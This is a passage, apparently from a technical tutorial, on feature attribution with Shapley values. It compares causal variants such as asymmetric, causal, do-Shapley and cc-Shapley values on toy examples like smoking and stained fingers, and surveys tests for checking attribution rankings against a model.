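In the example, smoking must come first. Once we know x₁, we expect x₂ to be 0.8x₁, so the expected output is 0.4x₁ + 0.6 × 0.8x₁ = 0.88x₁, and smoking gets all of it. Stained fingers get the rest, 0.6(x₂ − 0.8x₁), which is zero for anyone whose fingers are exactly as stained as their smoking predicts. The typical scores are 0.88 for smoking and 0.36 for stained fingers, so smoking now ranks first.

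This gives up the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage because, if one feature fully determines another, we may want the first to get all the credit. They also allow the opposite restriction, in which effects enter before their causes, to favour immediate causes over root causes. In the example, this order gives smoking 0.24 and stained fingers 0.92. The same graph can therefore produce either ranking, and the analyst has to choose between them.

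Frye and colleagues applied the cause-first version to the census network described earlier. They required age, sex, native country and race to enter before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex rose from a fairly small score to the largest, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy. It gets this score because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. This gives information about how incomes differ between men and women, but a network that never received the sex field could produce a similar result.

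Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that adding a causal link can change asymmetric Shapley values even when the link has no strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent features differ and 0 if they match, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. If we declare that the first feature precedes the second, their scores become 0 and 0.5, although the first has no effect on the second.

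### Intervening instead of observing

Heskes and colleagues keep every order and change the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues apply the "do" operator to a program's inputs, which gives marginal values, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world. Making someone smoke more would also stain their fingers, while painting their fingers brown would leave their smoking unchanged.

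| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v | Causal v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking only | 0.4x₁ | 0.88x₁ | 0.88x₁ |
| Stained fingers only | 0.6x₂ | 0.92x₂ | 0.6x₂ |
| Both | 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ |

The causal scores are 0.64x₁ for smoking and 0.6x₂ − 0.24x₁ for stained fingers, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.43. The smoking score is the sum of a direct effect of 0.4x₁, through the smoking field, and an indirect effect of 0.24x₁, through stained fingers.

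For a model that ignores one of two correlated features, the credit that the ignored feature gets depends on why the two are correlated. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, tabulates the possibilities, restated here as the share of the output predicted by the unused feature that goes to that feature:

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
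| Unused feature causes the used one | None | Half | All | Half |
| Used feature causes the unused one | None | Half | None | None |
| A third variable causes both | None | Half | Half | None |
| Each affects the other | None | Half | Half | Half |

Causal Shapley values give no credit to a proxy the model doesn't use if that proxy is only an effect of the driving feature or shares a cause with it. They still give credit to an unused feature that affects the driving feature.

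Heskes and colleagues regard that remaining credit as a strength. They trained an XGBoost model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13°C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal values were almost identical for the two days, with credit going mainly to temperature. In the causal values, the season also received credit, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Which explanation is better depends on what we want to know, because the temperature field has much the same effect on the model's output on both days, but only the causal explanation reflects the season's influence on temperature.

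### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

do-Shapley values replace the model's output with the outcome itself, Y. As Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define it, the value function is

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

In the example, setting smoking to x₁ changes the expected damage by x₁, setting stained fingers changes nothing, and setting both changes it by x₁. Smoking therefore scores x₁ and stained fingers score zero. Any feature without a causal path to the outcome scores zero, however strongly it correlates with the causes.

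This calculation doesn't use the weights 0.4 and 0.6, so a model that relied entirely on stained fingers would get the same ranking as one that relied entirely on smoking. Although do-Shapley values can identify the causes of lung damage, they can't explain a particular prediction.

A causal graph can also reduce the amount of computation. If x₁ affects the outcome only through another feature, setting x₁ makes no further difference once we have set that feature. Witter and colleagues group coalitions that must have the same value and evaluate each group once. With d features, the number of groups ranges from about d to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph.

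Witter and colleagues also prove that if the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they determine the effects of all coalitions. This requires only d checks, one per feature, instead of a potentially exponential number. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) states that the graph may include hidden common causes as long as the effects remain determinable. Both results still require a graph from another source.

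### Learning the graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to do without an expert's graph. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm tests which variables become independent once others are known, and draws a graph from the results.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along each path to the outcome and adding up the paths gives each feature's total effect.
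3. The method computes causal Shapley values and multiplies each by the feature's share of all the total effects.
4. It rescales the results so that they again sum to the prediction minus the average.

With the correct graph, stained fingers have no path to lung damage, so their score is zero. The rescaling then gives smoking the entire difference from the average prediction, including the part that the model computed from the fingers.

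A house painter might smoke slightly less than average (x₁ = −0.1) but have heavily stained fingers (x₂ = 2). The model's output for this painter is 1.16 above average, and Causal SHAP attributes that entire difference to smoking, even though smoking's score was −0.064 before rescaling.

This case is a counterexample to Ng and colleagues' claim that rescaling preserves SHAP's consistency property. If we halve the weight of stained fingers, smoking's contribution doesn't fall in either order, but its rescaled score drops from 1.16 to 0.56.

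Their main simulation has the same pattern as the smoking example. Smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drink, and coffee has no effect on the risk. In the reported scores, Causal SHAP gave coffee zero and KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Ng and colleagues took the correct scores from SHAP applied to a reduced set of features without coffee, so the comparison can't show whether the full model used coffee. (The errors they report as root mean squared errors, such as 0.0167 for Causal SHAP, are actually sums of squared errors.)

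They also ran an insertion test on real data about irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. The test adds features from the highest-ranked down and measures how well a random forest predicts at each step. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
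| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| Conditional (on-manifold) | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |
| Independent SHAP | 0.8527 ± 0.0326 | 0.5886 ± 0.0337 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8225 ± 0.0356 | 0.6177 ± 0.0170 |

Causal SHAP beat the best non-causal method by 0.0005 on the first dataset and 0.0008 on the second, but scores typically varied by about 0.02 between runs. On the bowel data, conditional values did slightly better on the other two measures. Even a larger gain wouldn't have shown that the causal ranking was right, because a good proxy helps a model predict and so does well on an insertion test.

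### Features that cancel noise

Zeroing features that don't cause the outcome doesn't help with diagnosis, where the useful features are often effects of the outcome. Diagnostic models can also rely heavily on suppressors, the noise-removing features introduced with the watermark example.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive the scores that common explanation methods give in a two-feature problem. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, and the second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. Most of the methods credit the second feature. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same for SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, but notes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate.

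In Wilming and colleagues' problem, the suppressor's weight can be many times that of the informative feature, but the suppressor can't rank first by marginal score. If the noise in the informative feature has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of c with the suppressor, the typical scores of the informative feature and the suppressor are in the ratio √(1 + s²) to |c|s, so the informative feature's is always larger.

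A suppressor that cleans several features at once can rank first. Suppose two blood markers each equal a separate disease signal plus the patient's age, where the signals and age are independent and standardised. The severity of the disease is the sum of the two signals. The best model is then

f = marker 1 + marker 2 − 2 × age

The typical marginal score is 2 for age and 1.41 for each marker, so age ranks first although it is unrelated to disease severity. With conditional values, age ranks last in this case, but its score is still substantial, at 0.58 compared with 0.75 for each marker.

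### Does a model depend on a suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that giving credit to features not associated with the outcome makes attributions unreliable for checking models, finding new relationships or choosing what to change. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is associated with the outcome. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still need age to interpret a blood pressure reading, because normal blood pressure rises with age.

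One objection is that the model does depend on age. In the blood-marker example, if a clerk enters an age one standard deviation too high, the predicted severity falls by 2. Haufe and colleagues reply that changing the suppressor in the world, here the patient's age, could leave the output unchanged, because both markers also rise as a patient ages and the changes cancel. Both claims are correct, since the first is about the value entered in the age field and the second is about the patient's actual age. The marginal ranking correctly shows that errors in the age field have a large effect on the prediction, but it doesn't imply that the model gives older patients lower scores.

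Haufe and colleagues extend their argument to protected attributes, which may score highly only because the model uses them to remove related differences from other features. This affects how to interpret the score, but a lender prohibited from using such an attribute as an input would still be using it.

The association requirement is also too strict for some interactions. In the example where the output is 1 if two features differ, neither feature alone is associated with the output, so the requirement would force both scores to zero even though the features together determine the output. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that looking at features one at a time isn't enough, but their example doesn't show this. They use the product of two independent 0/1 features, and each feature alone is associated with that product, since learning that one of them is 1 raises the expected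 product from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Why breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

Martin and Haufe's method, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), is meant to keep such interactions while removing the credit of suppressors. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

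Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25 and is unrelated to diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

Take two patients with a glucose reading of 130. One ate 20 grams of carbohydrates, so we would expect a reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The other ate 100 grams, which makes the expected readings 125 and 165. The first patient almost certainly has diabetes and the second almost certainly doesn't. These are the probabilities and the resulting Shapley scores, in percentage points:

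| | 20 g eaten | 100 g eaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing known | 15% | 15% |
| Carbohydrates known | 15% | 15% |
| Glucose known | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Both known | 99.4% | 0.04% |
| Score of glucose | +43.6 | −6.1 |
| Score of carbohydrates | +40.8 | −8.8 |

A large breakfast gets a negative score, and for the second patient it outranks glucose. The score is negative because the breakfast explains the high glucose reading, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes. Someone reading the chart could wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

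Glucose is a collider, a variable caused by two others, in this case breakfast and diabetes. These two causes are independent in the population but become related once we know the glucose level. Martin and Haufe define suppressors as features connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. Under their definition, a suppressor may also be informative by itself.

Their correction treats the feature being scored differently from the features already known, which they call its context. We observe the feature but intervene on the context:

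contribution of feature j = E[ Y | x_j, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

We then average this over all contexts S, using the usual Shapley weights. To score carbohydrates in the context of glucose, we imagine setting the patient's glucose to 130, say with an infusion. We can't infer anything about diabetes from that reading because we know the infusion caused it, so learning about breakfast doesn't change the 15% either. Carbohydrates contribute zero with or without glucose as context, so their score is zero.

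Glucose keeps the same score. Nothing else in the example affects what the patient eats, so setting the breakfast is equivalent to observing it, and knowing the breakfast still helps us interpret the glucose reading. However, the scores no longer sum to the change in the prediction. For the patient who ate 20 grams, the probability rose by 84.4 points, but the cc-Shapley scores sum to only 43.6. Martin and Haufe accept this gap as a consequence of treating the feature and its context differently.

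The other causal methods disagree on this example. do-Shapley gives both features zero credit, since neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, which both features affect, so they still give carbohydrates negative credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, with carbohydrates ordered before glucose, give carbohydrates zero credit and glucose the entire change.

Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values are inconsistent when one feature acts through another. Suppose diabetes raises glucose, which makes people thirsty. Glucose has to enter the calculation before thirst, and thirst then adds nothing, so it scores zero. If the causal order were reversed, with thirst affecting diabetes through glucose, thirst would enter first and get credit.

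### What cc-Shapley leaves in place

In a second simulation, the features were blood glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). Although a high BMI raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values for BMI tended to be negative, because BMI also helped to explain high sugar readings. cc-Shapley restored the positive sign. Correcting for suppressors can therefore also matter for a feature that does cause the outcome.

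Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When one feature was mainly a collider between another feature and the outcome, observing it often changed the other feature's regression coefficient, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley values matched each protein's individual association with the target more closely than ordinary Shapley values did. This is the expected result if collider bias caused the difference, but the correct scores for those data are unknown.

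cc-Shapley doesn't remove ordinary proxies. In the smoking example, stained fingers predict lung damage when we know nothing else, so they score 0.4x₂, against x₁ for smoking. Smoking ranks first, but the harmless stains still get credit.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because Martin and Haufe fit two prediction models for each combination of feature and context. With 20 features, each feature has more than half a million possible contexts. They suggest that faster approximations may help but haven't tested any.

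### If an arrow points the wrong way

All these corrections depend on the graph. The next table shows the typical scores in the smoking example, first with the correct graph and then with a graph in which stained fingers cause smoking, which causes lung damage. The data are the same in both cases.

| Method | Smoking, correct | Fingers, correct | Smoking, reversed | Fingers, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
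| Asymmetric | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Causal | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| do-Shapley | 1.00 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Reversing one arrow puts the proxy first under asymmetric and causal values, and gives it credit under do-Shapley.

The PC algorithm can't distinguish these two graphs because in both, all three variables are correlated, and stained fingers become independent of lung damage once we know how much someone smokes. The algorithm would leave the edge between smoking and fingers undirected, and IDA would return two possible effects of stained fingers on damage, 0 and 0.8. In Ng and colleagues' coffee simulation, the algorithm could find the directions because smoking and stress were independent causes of coffee drinking, a pattern that the reversed arrows wouldn't produce.

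Martin and Haufe learned the graphs of their random linear systems with a different algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, which can recover causal directions when the relationships are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed. Their simulations met both conditions. Both algorithms also assume that there are no hidden common causes, which is rarely safe for the kind of data discussed earlier. Small samples also make graphs harder to learn. The bowel dataset had 294 training cases and 31 features, which makes 465 pairs to test.

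Experts often know only part of the causal graph. Asymmetric Shapley values require only a partial order, such as placing demographic features before the rest. Causal Shapley values also require a judgement about whether features in the same group affect each other or share a hidden cause. In the smoking example, assuming a hidden common cause would make the causal values equal to the marginal ones, which rank stained fingers first.

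### Correcting the ranking or the model

Even with the right causal graph, correcting a ranking to favor the causes of the outcome can hide what the model does. The model overestimates the house painter's lung damage because of the stained fingers. Marginal values show this, with −0.04 for smoking and 1.2 for the stains. do-Shapley gives −0.1 for smoking and 0 for the stains, which correctly reflects what affects the painter's lungs but doesn't explain the overestimate. Causal Shapley values do explain it, with −0.06 for smoking and 1.22 for the stains, although their global ranking puts smoking first.

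A graph of the features can also omit the steps of a decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that refuses all women and checks only men's credit. When it refuses a woman with bad credit, her credit plays no part. But if half the applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are independent, her gender and credit each score −0.125 under marginal, conditional and causal values. The three kinds of values agree because neither feature affects the other.

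Urbaniak and colleagues instead consider what would have happened to a man who, like the woman in the example, had not failed a credit check. In a version of the example with some randomness, their method ranks gender above credit, 0.263 to 0.199. Without holding the credit check fixed, credit ranks above gender, 0.240 to 0.210. The method needs a full causal model that can simulate such alternatives, which is much more than a causal graph.

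Another option is to change the model so that its own ranking is more informative. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that changing an input moves a model's output on average exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold:

- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
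- The model has learned the probabilities exactly.
- Every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, not effects that happen to cancel.

An analyst then needs to know only which features come before the outcome. For 20 features, that takes 20 judgements instead of the roughly 200 needed for a full causal graph. If some direct causes are missing from the data, false positives can appear. The result fails completely if a missing cause has no recorded cause or effect to stand in for it.

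The diabetes example fails the second condition because glucose is an effect of the disease. The smoking model fails the third because it did not learn the relationship exactly. If it had, stained fingers would have a weight of zero and the marginal ranking would need no correction.

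## Which tests show that a ranking and a model disagree?

Anyone who can run a model can check a ranking against it, even without a causal graph. No single test of a real model detects every fault described so far, so it helps to combine several. In the examples below, features are standardised unless the text gives actual values.

### Changing one feature at a time

A perturbation test takes a sample of real cases, replaces one feature's value in each, leaves the other features unchanged and records how far the output moves. Repeating this for every feature gives a second ranking to compare with the SHAP ranking. Changing a feature that the model doesn't use never moves the output, even if that feature correlates strongly with a driver, so the test exposes credit that conditional Shapley values give to unused features.

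For a linear model, as noted earlier, replacing a feature with its average reproduces its marginal Shapley value. Shuffling its column instead gives an equivalent ranking. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling feature i raises the total squared error by an average of

2βᵢ² Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the cases. This depends only on the feature's weight and spread. The test therefore can't reveal that 10x₁ and −9x₂ mostly cancel in the earlier three-feature model. It would also confirm that the smoking model relies on the blood test, without showing that cotinine does no harm.

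The size of the effect depends on the replacement value, as the zeroing test on velocity showed. A fixed replacement can hide a feature entirely. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, each 0 or 1, that are always equal in the data. Zeroing either one never changes the output, because the other keeps its original value, so both features look unused. Shuffling either one would reveal that the model uses it, because replacing a 0 with a 1 raises the output. Sarpong and Commey want every attribution study to report the reference value, among other choices.

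Pandey's test raises an alarm when the consistency score is below 0.5 and zeroing the top-ranked feature moves the output by less than 0.05. Suppose geography is wrongly ranked first. For a customer whose geography score is 0.72, zeroing it moves the output by 0.036, which triggers the alarm. For a customer whose score is 1, the output moves by exactly 0.05, so there is no alarm, although the ranking is just as wrong. Comparing the top-ranked feature's effect with the largest effect of any feature would be safer.

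Replacing one of several correlated features also creates inputs unlike the real data. A simple check is to plot the model's outputs for the altered and real cases side by side. Borgonovo and colleagues did this for the Boston regression described earlier. Ordinary shuffling gave a land-zoning feature the highest importance, about 220, and produced a long tail of predictions that was absent for the real cases. When they kept the shuffled values realistic, the tail disappeared and the importance fell to 0.72. A random forest would pass this check even if it extrapolated badly, because it averages training outcomes and so can't predict values outside their range.

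### Comparing marginal and conditional values

We compute marginal and conditional Shapley values for the same model and cases. The two agree if the features are independent, so any difference beyond estimation error comes from dependence between features. If a score rises from zero in the marginal values to something substantial in the conditional values, an unused feature is getting credit for a driver's effect. If the scores of two correlated features both fall and no other score rises, their terms probably cancel, as in the three-feature model, where scores of 10 and 9 fell to 0.95 and 0.72.

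*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) prints a comparison of this kind for simulated data with four features. The scores are shares of the outcome's variance:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| G (correlated with D) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| C₁ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C₂ (correlated with D) | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Both columns sum to 0.88. G ties with C₁ under marginal values but gets more than twice as much credit under conditional values, and most of the increase comes from D.

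The analyst has to make sure that the software computes two different quantities. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of widely used SHAP software use marginal values by default, and TreeSHAP also offers the path-dependent variant. That variant isn't a reliable substitute for conditional values, since it matched them for only one of the two equivalent trees discussed earlier. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that estimates conditional values directly, but without confidence intervals of proven accuracy. A small conditional score may therefore result from estimation error.

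The comparison can't detect a proxy that the model has learned to use, because both kinds of value give that proxy credit.

### Adding a column that the model can't read

A control column shows how much credit the attribution method gives to a feature with no effect on the model. To build it, we use the perturbation test to find the main drivers, add them together, and add random noise. The explainer treats the column as an extra feature, but a small piece of code removes it before any data reach the model, so any credit it gets must come from the method.

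Exact marginal values and path-dependent TreeSHAP both give the control column zero. If an estimate of marginal values gives it a nonzero score, that score shows the size of the sampling noise. Under conditional values, the control's score shows how much credit a good summary can receive without influencing the model. If a real feature scores no higher than that, its score is not evidence that the model uses it. A column of noise would be a weaker control, because exact conditional values would give it zero too.

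Published tests of this type usually include the added material in the model's input. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts irrelevant features into the input of code-writing models to see whether an attribution method gives them low scores. Some are random, and others resemble genuine features. A high score could be an error of the method, but it could also mean that the inserted feature affected the model's output.

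The same ambiguity affects a larger experiment by González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*. González trained 12 kinds of model to predict which of 199 tumour peptides (short protein fragments) provoke an immune response. In five of them, including the linear models and a neural network, the peptide's source gene accounted for 69% to 82% of the total SHAP score. Retraining without the gene column showed that it was dispensable. When González shuffled the gene names among the peptides and retrained the models, the column, now meaningless, received the same share.

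The SHAP scores may well describe the trained models correctly, although González calls this a failure of SHAP. The 199 peptides come from 173 genes, so at least 147 genes appear only once. A model with a separate weight for each gene can use those weights to memorise individual peptides, even when the names are shuffled. González also computed the scores on the same peptides used to train the models. Only a control that the model can use during training can therefore detect reliance on noise.

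### Scoring correlated features as a group

Several near-copies of a feature can each score low even if the information they share drives the output. We can test for this by treating them as one player, so that the whole group is either known or missing. For a linear model with marginal values, the group's score for a case is the sum of its members' signed scores, so we must take absolute values only after adding. In the three-feature model, the pair x₁ and x₂ gets a typical score of 1.7, below the 3 of x₃, which shows that the pair's contributions partly offset each other.

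For other models, the individual scores may not add up to the group's score. In the earlier flagging example, velocity could trigger a flag only together with device age or geography. Velocity scored 2/3 and the other two scored 1/6 each. If device age and geography are treated as one player, a flag requires both that player and velocity, so each scores 1/2. The separate scores for device age and geography add up to only 1/3.

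*Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends the Owen value for related fraud signals, because combining them into a single player gives no information about the individual signals. The Owen value divides credit between groups and then within each group, which here gives device age and geography 1/4 each. The result depends on how the signals are grouped. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that common ways of dividing images into regions violate consistency properties that they consider necessary.

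If the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional values give each group the same score, so the choice of value function matters only within groups. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes bands that separate the credit determined by the data from the credit that depends on how we split jointly explained variance. The second kind can be large. When a driver has an unused proxy at a correlation of 0.9, the driver explains 100% of the variance if it comes first and 19% if it comes last, while the proxy explains 81% if it comes first and 0% if it comes last.

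Grouping features by pairwise correlation can also miss a feature that summarizes several drivers. Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5. The noisy index of ten drivers discussed earlier has a correlation of only 0.22 with each driver, so it would remain outside every group and still rank first.

### Removing a feature's unique information

Another approach is to delete a feature, retrain the model without it and measure how much worse the predictions get. Conditional permutation keeps the trained model and replaces the feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in five steps:

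1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by matching its quantiles.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases.
4. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions.
5. Convert the results to the original scale.

Both methods mostly measure what a feature adds to the others. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, both importances are proportional to the feature's squared weight times the variance it has left once we know the other features. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each feature's variance remains, so both lose about four-fifths of their importance. Dividing by the remaining variance would recover the weights, but this is exact only for linear models.

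Deleting features one at a time can make two identical features each appear unimportant. In an example from *Null importance*, the model outputs the average of two features that are always equal. We can delete either one without making the predictions worse, but the model uses both. Changing just one of them changes the output, so (0, 0) gives 0 and (2, 0) gives 1. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together before concluding that neither matters. A real cause can also appear unimportant if it affects the outcome only through another recorded feature.

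Retraining and conditional permutation can disagree about a proxy that the model uses but doesn't need. If we delete the proxy and retrain, the new model can use the driver instead and predict just as well. Conditionally permuting the proxy still changes the existing model's output, unless the proxy is an exact copy of the driver. Retraining therefore shows whether the developers could do without the proxy, while conditional permutation is better for auditing a deployed model.

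*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) does not settle which of the two is better in practice, because one requires a new model of the outcome and the other a model of the feature. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that offers both. The choice of model for the feature can greatly change the importance score. In the Boston regression, the five steps above gave the zoning feature an importance of 0.72, but a different way of generating realistic values gave it 54.

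### Retraining and comparing the gap with its variation

To test whether the order of two features would survive retraining, we train M models with different random seeds and score them all on the same cases. For each model, we subtract one feature's global score from the other's. If D is the average difference and s is its standard deviation across models, the test statistic is

Z = |D| / (s / √M)

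By convention, a value above 1.96 is evidence that the average difference isn't zero. With only five models, the threshold should be about 2.8, because five values give a poor estimate of s. The training must also involve some randomness.

Caraker and colleagues state that retraining reverses the pair at most about 2.5% of the time when Z is at least 1.96, but their formula contradicts this. If the differences are normally distributed, the proportion of single models that reverse the average order is Φ(−|D|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, the average difference is 0.39 standard deviations, so about 35% of models reverse the order. Training more models raises Z but doesn't reduce the proportion that reverse the order. A reversal rate of 2.5% would require a Z of 4.4 with five models or 9.8 with 25.

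The ratio of the average gap D to its standard deviation s is therefore more informative than Z. The earlier formula for how many models to average also follows from this ratio. The average gap over M models has a standard error of s/√M. For at most a 5% chance of the wrong order, D must be at least 1.645 standard errors, so M must be at least 2.71 × (s/D)².

| Gap ÷ standard deviation | Single models that reverse the order | Models needed for a 5% error |
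| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 44 |

Caraker and colleagues compared predicted and measured reversal rates for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, the formula predicted 22.7% and they measured 22.9%. For ratios below 0.5, it predicted 40% but they measured 18%, so the formula overstates the instability of the closest pairs.

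They also offer a shortcut for tree ensembles, which compares how often a single model's trees use each feature. In the breast tumour data, the shortcut flagged 49 pairs and 46 of them were unstable, but it found only 27% of all the unstable pairs. Their workflow treats one model's ranking as reliable if the shortcut flags nothing, which doesn't follow when the shortcut can miss most of the unstable pairs.

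Some of the variation may come from the explainer. To measure this, Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network with different reference samples, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable.

A single correlation for the whole ranking can stay high even when the top features trade places. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. But with 30 features, swapping the first and second still gives a correlation of 0.9996 between the two rankings. *AICO* (2025) instead reports each feature's median, highest and lowest rank over ten runs, which shows where in the ranking the changes occur.

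### Finding cases where the proxy and the driver disagree

When a proxy and a driver nearly always move together, the most informative cases are those where they differ. At a correlation of 0.9, the two differ by more than one standard deviation in about 2.5% of cases, or 250 customers out of 10,000. We can check whether the model's output follows the driver or the proxy for those customers. We have to hold the other drivers steady, since customers with an unusual combination of two features may be unusual in other ways.

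If the data contain too few exceptions, we can construct some by setting one feature high and the other low. This is the only option when the two features are exact copies. Constructed cases may be unlike anything in the data, so a result that appears only in them may not apply to real decisions.

Comparing the model's predictions with the actual outcomes can reveal a harmful shortcut. If the predictions follow the proxy while the outcomes follow the driver, the model has learned the wrong rule for those cases. Similarly, in the watermark experiment, the networks' accuracy fell when the watermark no longer matched the animal.

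However, observed outcomes can't expose every proxy. In the smoking example, people whose blood test indicates more smoking than they report do have more lung damage, on average, than their self-reports suggest, so the outcomes match the model's predictions. We would have to change cotinine without changing smoking to discover that cotinine itself does no harm.

Such experiments may need to be large. Caraker and colleagues calculate how many experimental cases it takes to tell which of two correlated features has the stronger real effect. The number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r)², where r is the correlation that remains during the experiment. When r is 0.9, the experiment needs 100 times as many cases as it would if it removed the correlation completely. Finding out which feature the model relies on is much easier, because we can query the model as often as we like and its outputs usually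 contain no noise.

### Running the procedure on known weights

An analyst can test the whole procedure by applying it to a model whose weights are known. The real table of features works best for this because it preserves their correlations. The analyst first replaces the model with a simple formula and explains the formula's outputs, which tests only the attribution method. The analyst then uses the formula to generate outcomes, adds noise, trains the usual type of model on them and explains that model's outputs. Any additional error in this second step comes from training.

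The formula should include uncorrelated features with the same weight as the correlated ones, as in the ten-feature model by Hooker and Mentch. The analyst also has to decide in advance which definition of importance to treat as correct, because the true value depends on how we shuffle the feature. At a correlation of 0.9, each feature in that model's correlated pair has a true importance of 0.167 if we shuffle it freely, but only 0.033 if we shuffle it so that its values stay consistent with the other feature.

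Borgonovo and colleagues tested several methods against the lower figure. Their restricted shuffling came close to it for linear models and neural networks, but results for random forests varied more. Another index, which measures small changes around real cases, gave the correlated pair the same importance as the uncorrelated features with equal weights. That result matches the weights but not the lower figure.

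Another test is to swap the model's weights on the driver and the proxy. If the same feature still ranks first, its rank isn't evidence of what the model uses.

### Which test finds which fault?

In the table, "partly" means that the test detects only some cases, or that its result could have another explanation, usually that features share information.

| Test | Credit to unused features | Cancellation | Extrapolation | Learned reliance on a proxy | Retraining instability |
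| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | Yes | No | Partly | Shows the reliance, not that it is a proxy | No |
| Marginal and conditional values | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Control column | Yes | No | No | Only if the model trains on it, and only for noise | No |
| Group scores | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Retraining without the feature | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
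| Conditional permutation | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Retraining with several seeds | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cases of disagreement | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if outcomes or experiments are available | No |
| Known weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if repeated |

The test in the last row checks the procedure, not the deployed model. A procedure that works on known weights can still fail on the deployed model because of a problem the simulation didn't include.

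### An audit of the risk model

Suppose a bank uses the risk model with weights of 0.55 for velocity, 0.35 for device age and 0.05 for geography. Velocity and device age are independent, and geography is 0.7 times velocity plus 0.7 times device age, plus noise that makes up 2% of its variance. The bank's report ranks geography first, and an auditor who can run the model wants to know why. These are the results to expect, as standard deviations:

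| | Velocity | Device age | Geography | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
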